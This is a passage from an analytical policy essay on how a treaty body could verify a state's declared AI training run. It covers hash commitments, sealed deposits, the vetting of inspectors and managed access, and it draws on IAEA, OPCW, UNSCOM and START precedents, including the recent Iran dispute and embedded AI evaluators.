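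A state can withhold records in its custody, as Iran has done. In February 2021 it stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from some of the agency's own surveillance cameras. It promised to store them and hand them over if the parties revived the 2015 nuclear deal. They did not, and years later the agency still had not seen the recordings.

A sealed cabinet would make tampering harder. State A and the treaty body would each put a seal on it, and inspectors would check the treaty body's seal on every visit, as the IAEA routinely does. If the seal was broken or the contents were missing, inspectors could report that State A could no longer demonstrate compliance. But a seal protects the records only once it has been applied, so it can't show that the right records went into the cabinet.

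### A sealed deposit

State A could also leave a locked copy with somebody else. The simplest version is a safe with two locks, one for State A and one for the treaty body. The electronic version is an encrypted file that the treaty body stores but cannot read, because State A keeps the key. State A cannot alter the stored file.

The difficult choice is who may open the deposit if State A refuses consent. Cryptographers can split a key into three shares so that any two will rebuild it and one alone reveals nothing. State A, the treaty body and a neutral government could take one share each. The other two could then open the deposit even if State A objected, but few defence ministries would agree to that. If the treaty required all three shares, State A could block any opening. The deposit would then prevent tampering and accidental loss, but it would not help if State A stopped cooperating.

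Encryption can also fail with age. A thief who copies an encrypted file today can store it until somebody finds a weakness in the method. A deposit is therefore a reasonable place for information that will soon be out of date, such as the cluster's detailed activity logs, but not for an ally's name, which may have to stay secret for longer than the encryption lasts.

### Fixing a document without handing it over

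With a cryptographic commitment, State A keeps the document but cannot change it unnoticed. The method uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, produces a code usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 code.

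The ministry would proceed like this:

1. It finishes the document and generates a random value 256 bits long.
2. It puts the random value in front of the document and hashes the two together: code = SHA-256(random value, document).
3. It lodges the code with the treaty body, which records the time. The document and the random value stay at the ministry.
4. When inspectors need to check the document, the ministry shows them both. They compute the hash again and compare it with the lodged code.

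If the codes match, the document is the one the ministry had in step 1. The treaty body could also give State B a copy of the code. State B would learn nothing about the document but would know that neither State A nor the treaty body could later substitute another code.

The random value is essential because many facts in a declaration are easy to guess. Suppose the ministry hashed its FLOP total alone, written as 3.00 x 10^23. State B already knows from the chips and dates that the total is probably between 2.20 and 3.70 x 10^23. Only 151 figures with two decimal places lie in that range. State B can hash all of them in a fraction of a second, and the one whose code matches is the ministry's total. If the ministry wrote five decimal places, State B would have to try 150,001 figures, which would still take less than a second.

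Hashing the whole page would give little protection if the page were a standard form. With 90 possible start dates, 60 possible durations, two number formats, four size bands, two starting points and a thousand plausible combinations of techniques, there would be about 86 million different pages, and State B could hash them all on an ordinary laptop in a minute or so. If a random 256-bit value were hashed with the page, State B would have to test each page with about 10^77 possible values, which no computer could do.

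The training data needs even more care. If the ministry lodged a separate code for every document in its training set and left out the random values, State B could hash its own diplomatic cables and look for matches. State B would learn from each match that State A had intercepted that cable.

The random values also have to be stored separately from the codes, because an employee of the treaty body who had both could test guesses as State B did in the example. The ministry needs a backup of the random values, since it can't open a commitment without the matching value, but it should keep the backup somewhere it controls, such as a safe in one of its embassies.

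State A will sometimes want to open one part of a record and keep the rest closed. It can commit to each field of the written declaration separately and use a Merkle tree for the training data. The ministry divides the data into about a million blocks and hashes each with its own random value. It then hashes the resulting codes together in pairs, repeating this for 20 rounds until one code is left, and lodges that final code. To open a single block, it shows inspectors the block, its random value and the 20 codes that connect it to the top. Inspectors choose which blocks to see only after the ministry has lodged the final code, so the ministry can't prepare a few clean blocks in advance.

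### What a matching code leaves open

A commitment proves that nobody has changed a document, but not that the document was true. If the ministry writes that its run starts from random numbers when it actually starts from a downloaded model, the code for that false statement will still match.

State A might also prepare two versions of a record, submit a code for each, and later open whichever suited it. The treaty should therefore allow only one code for each item in each run. State A could still refuse to open a code, or say that it had lost the random value needed to do so. Inspectors should treat both as a denial of access, because otherwise a state could easily escape an investigation by saying it had lost the value.

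Commitments are still useful if the ministry lies, because it has to decide on its account before it knows which parts inspectors will examine. All later evidence has to be consistent with that account.

The treaty body could go further and supply some of the randomness used to set the model's starting parameters. The ministry would first lodge a code for its training program. The treaty body would then send it a random number, which the program would use to generate the parameters. Inspectors at the ministry could repeat that step and get the same parameters. Since the ministry could not have known the number in advance, parameters made this way could not contain an older model's training.

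The ministry would still have to show that the run began from those parameters. Suppose it saved 100 checkpoints, one about every four hours. Inspectors could re-run the first stretch and five others picked at random to check whether each led to the next checkpoint. This would take about a day on the ministry's own 512 chips, but inspectors would have to trust those chips. On a separate cluster of 16 H100s, running at the same 40% of peak, it would take about 33 days.

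Even then, if the ministry swapped in an old model once, halfway through the run, five random picks would have only about a 5% chance of including the stretch where it happened. Inspectors could improve their odds by comparing neighbouring checkpoints first, since a swap would probably change the parameters much more than four hours of training does. That comparison needs little computing and could take place at the ministry.

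### Tools that exist and tools that need work

State A could use some of these methods tomorrow, but others depend on equipment that nobody has yet shown to work between hostile governments.

| Tool | What it would do for this run | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and digital signatures | Send the written declaration safely | In everyday use |
| Hash commitments and Merkle trees | Fix the code, data and checkpoints | In everyday use for other purposes; the treaty body would need agreed file formats |
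| Electronic seals | Show whether anyone has opened the evidence cabinet | In routine use by the IAEA |
| Re-running parts of a run | Test the starting point and the order of the checkpoints | Possible on the ministry's chips; needs a cluster that both sides trust |
| Recording devices attached to chips | Tie the saved checkpoints to what the chips really did | Needs building and testing against determined opponents |
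| Mathematical proofs about hidden data | Prove a claim without showing the evidence | Practical for simple claims about numbers, but not for a run of this size |

Re-running is probably the most urgent gap to fill, and State A's case shows that even a small trusted cluster would be valuable. Engineers would also have to agree on how closely results must match, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different results. If the tolerance is too loose, a ministry could hide changes within it.

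With the proofs in the last row, which cryptographers call zero-knowledge proofs, State A could commit to its FLOP total and prove that the hidden figure is below 10^24. This would prove only that the number the ministry wrote down is below the cap, which a size band shows just as well. A proof covering the training itself would be far more informative, but it would take far more computing. If proving each step took even a thousand times as much computing as performing it, a proof of this 17-day run would occupy the ministry's cluster for 47 years.

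Hash functions also become less secure as researchers find weaknesses in them. In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same code under SHA-1, an older function. Such a weakness would let State A swap a document, but would not by itself let State B read one. The treaty body should ask for two codes from differently designed functions, each with its own random value, and have states submit new ones when experts begin to doubt either function.

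### Dividing up State A's file

No single location suits the whole file. The treaty body needs some facts before the run starts, and it needs to be sure that the rest won't change. State A could divide the material like this:

| Material | What the treaty body holds | What stays at the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register entry | The entry number; the register itself is on a separate system | Purchase and installation records |
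| Start and end dates | The dates, on a HIGHLY PROTECTED sheet | Cluster logs and meter readings, under seal |
| Number format and size band | Both, on the PROTECTED sheet | The calculation behind the band |
| Exact FLOP total | A code | The figure, for use only if inspectors dispute the band |
| Starting point | A one-line statement, and the random number it supplied | The starting parameters |
| Techniques | Their names on the approved list | Engineers' notes |
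| List of omissions | General categories, such as "some training data", and a code for the details | The details, including any ally's name |
| Training code | A code, lodged before the run | The program, in the sealed cabinet |
| Training data | One code for the whole set, lodged before the run | The data |
| Checkpoints | Codes, lodged during the run | The checkpoints, in the sealed cabinet |
| Test results | Whether the model stayed below an agreed danger level | Full scores, fixed by a code |
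| Inspectors' working material | Their findings on compliance | Laptop drives and other notes |
| Random values for the commitments | None | One set, with a backup at an embassy |

The ministry should lodge the checkpoint codes every day, because waiting until the end would give it more time to invent a consistent false history. But uploading only on the 17 days of the run would reveal its dates to anyone watching the traffic. A hash code looks exactly like a random number, so State A could hide the dates by uploading one code every day of the year and sending random numbers when the cluster was idle. Limiting it to one upload a day would also prevent it from lodging spare codes to choose from later.

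The two sides would need different deadlines for deleting their copies. The treaty body could replace the exact dates with a year once it had made its finding and the deadline for challenging that finding had passed. The ministry should keep the cabinet sealed for as long as it uses the model or anything built from it, since a defector might raise doubts about the starting point at any time.

If hackers emptied the treaty body's main system, State B might learn the training run's dates, size band and techniques. If it also had the chip register, it could estimate the ministry's efficiency. The leak would be serious, but it would not include the model or the intelligence archive. If State A stopped cooperating, the treaty body would still have the written declaration and a set of codes it could not open. It could report the refusal but not finish its check.

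The plan is weakest on the training data. The code ties State A to the archive it says it used, and inspectors can open a few blocks to check that they contain real text. To confirm that the model learned from that archive, inspectors would have to re-run part of the training. They would have to use the ministry's own chips until they have a cluster that both sides trust.

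## Choosing who may read the declaration and inspect the site

Some of the treaty body's staff will have to read State A's file, and inspectors will have to visit the ministry. However well the treaty body stores the file, it can't erase what these people remember. State A will therefore want a say in who they are, and as few of them as possible.

### Rules for staff

The OPCW grants access to confidential information according to what each job requires. Each post has a written description specifying which confidential information its holder needs, if any. Rank alone doesn't give anyone access, so a director whose work doesn't require State A's declaration may not see it.

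The OPCW's confidentiality annex also requires every employee to sign a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave. The annex separately forbids former staff to disclose secrets, with no time limit. An analyst who discloses a secret in the sixth year after leaving therefore breaks the treaty's rule but not the signed agreement. Some secrets, such as an ally's name, need protection for more than five years, so an AI treaty should make each agreement last until the secrecy markings on everything the person has read expire.

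The agreements also need an exception for people who report cheating. Under the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues, contract terms cannot stop anyone from reporting a violation in good faith to the coalition or to any member state. This wording could let an inspector take State A's secrets to State B. The treaty should instead name an official, outside the inspectors' chain of command, who is cleared to hear such reports. Without such an official, an inspector who thinks a superior has suppressed a finding must keep quiet or go to outsiders, the choice that OPCW staff faced over the chemical attack at Douma in Syria.

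The OPCW trains staff throughout their employment, and managers consider how well staff have protected secrets when reviewing their performance. After a reorganisation, staff who handle confidential material should get any extra training within three months.

Before clearing an employee to read confidential files about a state, the OPCW must give that state at least 30 days' notice. It also keeps a register of the staff who regularly see each state's information. The notice doesn't let the state veto office staff, but it is still useful because the state's own security service may know something about the person that the OPCW does not. An international secretariat can't investigate an applicant's debts, relatives and foreign contacts as a national security service can.

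But thirty days is longer than State A's whole run, so the treaty body would need a standing pool of readers whose names State A had received months earlier.

### Refusing an inspector

States have more power over the people who enter their territory. The OPCW sends each member the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. Under Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state has 30 days to reject anyone on the list, without giving a reason. Anyone it does not reject in that time is accepted. It can also object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and the state may not remove anyone from an inspection team once it has received notice of that inspection.

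That last rule is worth copying. State A could screen inspectors thoroughly in advance, but on the eve of the visit it couldn't drop the one engineer likely to spot a fraud.

The IAEA's rules are similar. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency proposes an inspector and the state has 30 days to reply. The state can also object after accepting someone, and the agency must then propose a replacement. States with an Additional Protocol have three months to reject an inspector, after which silence counts as consent. In both organisations, the Director-General can take the matter to the governing body if refusals start to obstruct inspections.

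The IAEA's staff have secrecy duties too. The 1968 rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), bar the agency from passing what it learns to any state, organisation or person, with narrow exceptions such as necessary reports to its Board. Scher and colleagues write that staff face criminal penalties for leaks. The agency has no criminal court, so a prosecution would depend on national law and on whether the person had immunity.

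A state can seriously damage inspections by lawfully refusing inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023. It withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who, by the IAEA's count, made up about a third of the most experienced group assigned to the country. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called the move disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran replied that its agreement allowed it to refuse inspectors, and that the United States and three European governments had been abusing the agency's Board for political purposes.

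The text allowed Iran to refuse inspectors, but Grossi was right that doing so harmed inspections. A state can accept a hundred inspectors and still cripple inspections by refusing the five who understand its most important plant. An AI treaty should therefore set a minimum number of accepted inspectors for each skill. State A could refuse any individual, as long as it always had, say, five accepted inspectors who could read training code and five who could check chips.

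### How many readers are too many

Nobody knows how likely a cleared reader is to leak a secret, so the following figures are purely hypothetical. Suppose each reader has a 0.2% chance of disclosing State A's declaration in any year, whether by carelessness, conviction or bribery, and that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. With 30 readers over ten years, there are 300 reader-years, and the chance of at least one leak is:

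1 - 0.998^300 = 45%

With five readers, there are 50 reader-years and the chance is about 10%. The next table shows how much this figure depends on the invented rate.

| Yearly chance per reader | Five readers, ten years | 30 readers, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2% | 14% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% |

The OPCW's record is a very rough check on the middle row. The OPCW has about 500 staff and roughly one breach a year in the most serious class, or about 0.2% per employee per year. But many employees never see a secret declaration, and a serious breach doesn't always give a rival a secret.

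Counting posts also understates the risk, because people who leave a job still remember what they read. If five new readers replace the original five after five years, ten people know the secret in the second half of the decade, and the chance of a leak rises from 10% to 14%.

The weakest assumption is that each reader's chance of leaking is independent of the others'. If all the readers use the same computer system, one intruder can take the file from it. A 0.2% yearly chance of such a theft adds up to about 2% over ten years, whether there are five readers or 30. Each reader's chance of leaking can also vary with the size of the group. Members of a large group may be more careless because investigators would find it harder to trace a leak to any of them. But if only five people know State A's secret, State B's intelligence service can concentrate on those five.

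With fewer readers, a lie is also more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of spotting that State A started from an old model. Three experts working independently would catch it 94% of the time, and five would catch it 99% of the time. Another 25 would add almost nothing to detection while multiplying the risk of a leak. Real experts often share training and blind spots, so the benefit of the fourth or fifth is probably even smaller, unless they come from different backgrounds. Three to six readers seems reasonable for the most sensitive material.

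### Managed access, step by step

Managed access lets a state protect unrelated secrets during an inspection. The most detailed rules are for challenge inspections, in Part X of the same *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. In outline, a visit goes like this:

1. The host learns which site the inspectors want at least 12 hours before they reach its border. No member of the team may be a citizen of the host or of the state that asked for the inspection.
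2. At the border, the host checks the team's equipment and may exclude anything that lacks the right documents or doesn't match its approved description.
3. The two sides negotiate the boundary of the site. Inspectors film and log vehicles leaving it, and may search them within agreed limits.
4. The host gives a briefing and points out equipment, papers and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons.
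5. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see. The host must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
6. For anything it keeps hidden, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that it isn't part of a violation. It might lift one corner of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
7. The inspection ends within 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it.
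8. The team reports its findings and how much access it had. The host sees a draft of the final report and may ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of the version it circulates, but the OPCW decides.

Here too, inspectors may not record unrelated secrets unless the host asks them to. If they pick up such information by accident, they must return it or destroy it under the host's supervision. Anything not on the list of material copied to the host counts as unrelated. Material the host considers confidential may leave the site only if the host consents or has received a copy.

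To prevent secrets from leaving by accident, inspectors may have to clean their equipment, change their clothes or leave personal belongings outside. Residue on a sleeve, for example, can reveal what a chemical plant makes. If these steps aren't enough, inspectors must leave the equipment behind. But the host cannot keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if the team still considers it relevant after consulting the host. Otherwise, a state that had broken the treaty could withhold evidence by calling it unrelated.

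The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol provides for managed access, which lets a state restrict inspectors' access to protect commercial secrets, information useful for making weapons, and the safety and security of a plant. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes managed access as one of the major issues in the 1996 and 1997 negotiations. The model text doesn't mention military secrets in general, which is one reason the United States insisted on its national security exclusion.

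### The same visit at State A's ministry

The chemical weapons rules are based on the assumption that secrets and evidence are usually in different places. For example, an inspector looking for nerve agent doesn't need to see the radar in the next room. At State A's ministry, the code and data are both the most sensitive secrets and the best evidence, so some of the usual precautions would work much better than others.

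| Precaution at a chemical site | Equivalent at the ministry | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Log off computers | Close everything except the declared run | Yes, if the run has its own machines |
| Cover equipment | Hide racks that belong to other projects | Only if inspectors can confirm that the racks hold no extra AI chips |
| Let inspectors choose rooms at random | Let them choose checkpoints and blocks of data at random | Yes |
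| Test only for listed chemicals | Use software that answers only whether a file matches its lodged code | Yes, if both sides trust the software |
| Admit one inspector alone | Let one engineer read the code | Yes, but colleagues can't check the conclusion |

Software that gives yes-or-no answers is the most promising of these, because it lets inspectors check secret information without reading it. But it can answer only the questions someone thought to program. An engineer reading the code might notice a strange instruction to load a file halfway through the run, so at least one person should still read the code.

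Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA lets inspectors operate a facility, and OPCW inspectors ask the host's staff to perform any operation they need. Likewise, at the ministry, State A's engineer would type the commands to run the software while an inspector watched. This protects the cluster from sabotage, but the engineer could substitute a doctored program, so the inspector should first check the program against a code that both sides recorded before the visit.

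OPCW inspectors may also interview a site's staff in the presence of the host's officials. The host may object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the team disagrees, the host receives the question in writing, and the inspection report can record any refusal to answer. In an inspection of an AI training run, it would be hard for the host to dismiss a question about which parameters the run started from as irrelevant.

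The chemical timetable, which allows 108 hours between the inspectors' landing and their entry, is too slow for AI. State A's cluster performs 7.9 x 10^22 FLOP in that time, so if the ministry began retraining an old model when the inspectors landed, it could be almost 80% of the way to the post-training cap when they entered. The draft AI agreement allows only 24 hours between the Executive Council's call for a challenge inspection and the inspectors' entry.

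The draft is also stricter than the OPCW's rules about people leaving the site. OPCW inspectors may not search them, which is reasonable if the suspected violation involves tonnes of chemicals. The ministry's finished model could fit on a memory card in somebody's pocket, so the draft lets officials inspect people as well as vehicles. Even a good search wouldn't stop the ministry from erasing a model within minutes. Inspecting quickly matters less if State A has already lodged codes for its checkpoints, because a missing file would itself be evidence.

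OPCW inspectors' papers have diplomatic immunity, so State A could not search a notebook it suspected of containing secrets. The rule that the host must receive copies partly makes up for this, but it relies on the inspectors' honesty. At a training site, State A should supply numbered notebooks and keep them in the locked cabinet with the laptop drives.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

A host government's worst fear is that an inspector works for someone else, as happened in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) oversaw the destruction of Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. Governments lent it most of its inspectors, and some also gave it intelligence, including photographs from American U-2 spy planes.

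The commission needed the help. Until 1995, Iraq denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. To find out what else Iraq was hiding, the inspectors began listening to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units they suspected of moving documents and equipment before they arrived.

In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence technicians hid antennas in the network that carried pictures from the commission's monitoring cameras, and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling the commission.

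Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years. It expelled the Americans among them in November 1997 and blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine, two months later. American officials defended the intelligence work as necessary to uncover what Iraq was hiding. The units suspected of hiding weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so it was almost impossible to learn about one activity without learning about the other. Richard Butler, the commission's chairman, denied knowingly spying for any government.

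Each side had a good argument, because Iraq was deceiving the inspectors and the United States was using them as cover. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, and the commission never went back. Its successor, created a year later, employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

Direct employment would also suit an AI treaty body, but it wouldn't have stopped the hidden antennas. A spy could make even better use of a meter or recording device attached to State A's chips. State A should be able to choose at random between two identical devices, install one and take the other apart, so that whoever built them can't know which one it will examine.

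### Iran since 2025

Iran's dispute with the IAEA raises the harder question of whether a state must admit inspectors while other states are attacking it. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed facilities since. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the latest quarter.

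Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In a report on 13 November, the agency proposed that Iran take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

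Iran argues that nobody can expect normal inspections during a war. In September it called them "materially impracticable", according to the state broadcaster PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026). Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the agency, said in November that blaming Iran confused cause and effect and punished the victim, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume full inspections when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also complains that the United States offered rewards for nuclear information, and alleges that the agency's data reached Iran's enemies.

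Iran's argument is strongest for the damaged sites, where an attacker could learn from an inspector's report what had survived. Iran also has reason to worry about the reward offer, which gives anyone who has seen the sites a motive to talk. But a state that had moved its uranium to a secret workshop would make the same arguments. After about a year and a half without access, the agency can't tell whether Iran fears leaks or is hiding uranium.

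State A could be in Iran's position, because the draft AI agreement permits military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, so the agreement's inspectors might be collecting information for a future attack. The treaty should settle in advance what happens if inspectors can't visit. One option is for the run's approval to lapse automatically, whoever is to blame, and for State A to lose the right to train until they return. After an attack, inspectors could count the working and the destroyed chips but report only how many were missing. That figure would show whether State A had moved any chips, but it wouldn't reveal to the attacker how many still worked.

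### American limits on chemical inspections

The United States has long pressed other countries to accept inspections, but it reserves a right to refuse them. Since 1998, the president has had the power to turn away chemical inspectors from any American facility where a visit "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States" (US Code, *National security exception*, 2019). But the Code makes it illegal for a factory owner, or anyone else, to wilfully refuse entry to an authorised inspection.

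The president may also object to individual inspectors. Under the US Code, the president should give great weight to a belief that the person has belonged to a group involved in terrorism, has done something that would be a felony in the United States, or would endanger the country's security or economic well-being. The last ground could cover an honest chemist who once worked for a foreign competitor. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it also required inspectors' samples to stay in the country for analysis.

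The argument for these limits is that the convention lets a rival demand access to almost any building, and no government can promise to open a nuclear weapons laboratory at 12 hours' notice. The law permits a refusal without requiring one, and the president is accountable for the decision. The argument against them is that the convention already protects military secrets. A state may restrict what inspectors see, but it must allow "the greatest degree of access" and offer other evidence for whatever it hides. The convention does not let a state refuse an inspection altogether, and if the United States claims that power, every other state can too.

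The critics have the better argument, particularly for an AI treaty. The American right of refusal hardly mattered in the convention's first 25 years because no member requested a challenge inspection. Under the draft AI agreement, inspectors would visit before every run in the reporting band, so a right of refusal would come up constantly. The treaty should let State A refuse a visit only if it also gives up the run.

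The rule about samples is easier to accept, and it resembles the draft AI agreement's ban on removing data. Its drawback is that the tests then happen on equipment the host controls.

### Inspectors from the United States and China

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of the two states in dispute from OPCW challenge inspection teams. The draft AI agreement instead has American and Chinese inspectors decide whether a training run may start. Either can withhold approval or demand changes, so a run at an American defence facility could not start until a Chinese inspector had read the code on site and approved it.

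There is a serious case for letting the United States and China inspect each other. Rivals often trust only their own people, and neither country would have to worry that a neutral inspector was incompetent or bribed. Mutual inspection also discourages abuse, since an American inspector who steals Chinese code must expect a Chinese inspector to do the same. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases under the nuclear treaties of 1987 and 1991.

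But missile inspectors mostly counted and measured large objects, and a missile's dimensions reveal much less than a training program does. At the former missile factories they monitored continuously under the 1987 treaty, inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles at the gates but could not enter the factories. The balance of fear also doesn't protect smaller countries. If State A is one of them, inspectors from both superpowers will read its secrets, but its officials will inspect neither superpower.

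The draft also sets no deadline for the inspectors' decision and no criteria for it beyond the check for approved techniques. An inspector could delay a rival's military model for months by repeatedly asking for changes. The draft lets the inspected state approve the members of a challenge team but has no similar provision for the inspectors who approve training runs.

A better arrangement would follow the model of inspections at the missile factories. American and Chinese inspectors would stay outside the computing hall, check the power supply and chip count, and choose at random which checkpoints and data blocks to test. Three inspectors employed by the treaty body, none from State A, the United States or China, would work inside, reading the code and running the tests. They would tell the American and Chinese inspectors only whether each test passed. The treaty body would have seven days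 to decide and could refuse only for reasons listed in the treaty.

Washington and Beijing might reject this because they would have to trust strangers. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise. If the host agrees, the state that requested a challenge inspection can send an observer, who sees what the host allows, makes recommendations and may contact their embassy throughout. At a training site, the observer would have to give up contact with the embassy, at least until the host had checked what they were taking away.

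The draft's main concession to defence ministries is to replace some physical access with automated monitoring. This concession applies to the routine monitoring of chips, but it doesn't mention the separate requirement that American and Chinese inspectors be physically present to approve a run. The drafters need to decide which rule takes priority.

The other weakness is that automated monitoring isn't ready. Scher and colleagues think a chip's owner could probably get around current technology, so they expect either constant on-site inspection or chips that stay switched off until better tools exist. For now, lighter access would mean weaker checks at the sites where a state would prefer to cheat. Scher and colleagues also admit that other members might see the difference in treatment as unfair. It would be safer to send fewer inspectors to sensitive sites and let them see more.

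### Evaluators inside AI companies

Scher and colleagues also propose placing American and Chinese auditors permanently inside high-risk organisations. They mention the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. AI companies began trying something similar in late 2026, though with evaluators they had chosen themselves.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six METR staff members had access much like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

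OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments", published in mid-November, names four organisations that each work within an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

State A would probably find Anthropic's terms easier to adapt, because six named people are easier to vet and watch than the staff of four organisations. If each reader had a hypothetical 0.2% chance of leaking something each year, the chance of at least one leak among six readers over ten years would be about 11%. Dividing the work as OpenAI does means that an evaluator who turns out to be a spy can steal only one part of the secret. But some questions require seeing more than one part. To find out whether State A started from an old model, at least one inspector must compare the code with the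 first checkpoints.

Redactions are tolerable in a treaty if inspectors can disclose that they exist, as METR did in its October report on Anthropic. Delaying publication would also do little harm if the treaty body got the result immediately. But if a state could delay sending the result to the treaty body, it could finish a 17-day run before anyone objected.

METR now works inside two competing companies, and each has to trust it not to carry secrets to the other. Treaty inspectors would be in the same position if they read State A's code in March and State B's in April. Banning inspectors from working in more than one state would make inspections harder to staff, because few engineers have the skills. It would also make inspectors worse at noticing an odd military run, because they would have seen fewer runs to compare it with.

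The greater danger comes when inspectors change jobs. An engineer who has read the ministry's code can't forget a clever method, and might use it for a new employer without meaning to steal anything. A secrecy agreement forbids disclosure, but it doesn't stop a former inspector from joining State B's laboratory the following week. The treaty body should pay departing inspectors to stay out of AI development for two years, which is how long the default secrecy mark on techniques would last.

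## Deciding which other states see the declaration

Even if the inspectors convince the treaty body that State A's run is lawful, State B still has to decide whether to accept the body's word or ask to read the declaration and judge for itself. The more of the declaration State B reads, the less it has to trust the body, but the more it learns about the ministry.

OPCW rules distinguish dissemination (sharing within the organisation and its member governments) from release (disclosure to anyone else). State B is a member, so State A will worry about dissemination first.

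### How earlier treaties shared information

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention routinely receive one another's declarations. Paragraph 2(b) of the OPCW's confidentiality annex entitles each member to the data it needs to be sure the others are complying. This data includes every initial and annual declaration, whatever its secrecy level, and general reports on the results of verification.

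Governments were hesitant to accept this. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that many of those involved thought the convention could put more secrets at risk than any earlier arms control agreement. Chemical companies supported it but wanted protection for their trade secrets, and some developing countries cited military secrecy as a reason to resist intrusive inspections. It helped that the final text kept the most sensitive material (the samples, site plans and process data that inspectors see) out of routine circulation. It also helped that each government received all the others' declarations in exchange for its own.

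The IAEA shares little of what states declare to it. Under its 1968 rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, it may give its Board specific information about a state "only to the extent necessary" for safeguards. With the Board's approval it may publish summarised lists of the items it safeguards, but publishing anything more also requires the consent of every state directly concerned. Other governments therefore see mainly the agency's conclusions and the facts the Director General uses to support them.

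This suited states with civil nuclear industries, whose declarations could have helped foreign competitors. Greco reported that the agency had a good record on secrecy, with few allegations against its staff, none of them very significant. The bigger concern in 1991 was whether it could give early warning of a weapons programme. Inspectors had just discovered how much Iraq had hidden, and Greco warned that too much secrecy could weaken confidence in a treaty.

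Under the START treaties, American and Soviet (later Russian) officials sent data directly to each other, with no international inspectorate between them. Each government compared what it received with its own satellite images and inspection results. A separate agreement let officials use site coordinates and diagrams for treaty work, but neither side could publish them unless both agreed.

The United States and the Soviet Union each expected the other's intelligence services to study everything it disclosed. Greco notes that the INF Treaty of 1987, on intermediate-range missiles, barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without permission from "the inspecting Party". An American inspector needed permission from Washington rather than Moscow. Each side could accept this because it received the same kind of data in return, and because satellites had already found most of the missile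 silos.

Rivals that make a treaty with each other usually do their own checking. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification arrangements in 31 agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. In agreements with more parties, states inspected each other in 53% of arrangements, and international bodies carried out the inspections in the rest.

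The nuclear test-ban treaty has not entered into force, but its international data centre distributes readings from a worldwide network of sensors to member states so that governments can do their own analysis, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024).

| Arrangement | What another member receives | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations and general reports on verification | The OPCW, though members can form their own view |
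| IAEA safeguards | Conclusions and selected supporting facts | The agency's staff and Board |
| START I | The rival's data, including coordinates and site diagrams | Each party |
| Nuclear test ban | Readings from the sensor network | Each party |

Like the START parties, State A has a military secret and a rival, but it can't count on an even exchange, because State B will have nothing comparable to offer if it does no run in the reporting band this year. The test-ban model is also hard to copy, because a seismometer records little that a government wants to hide, while a power meter at the ministry would reveal the dates of the run.

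### What the two drafts would tell State B

*Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It requires even more secrecy than the IAEA does. The treaty body shares nothing about a declared run unless it determines that the run violates the treaty. It must then give every party enough information to judge whether a violation occurred.

Scher and colleagues replaced this rule with nearly the opposite one. In their version, the Technical Body gives the United States and China "all information it receives or generates", and may not filter or withhold any of it. They believe each country will insist on verification based on its own analysis, and they value the redundancy.

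The clause names those two countries, not the Executive Council. A third country that joined the council would gain a veto but no automatic right to the files. What State B learns therefore depends on which country it is:

| | Earlier draft, any State B | Later draft, State B is the United States or China | Later draft, State B is another country |
|---|---|---|---|
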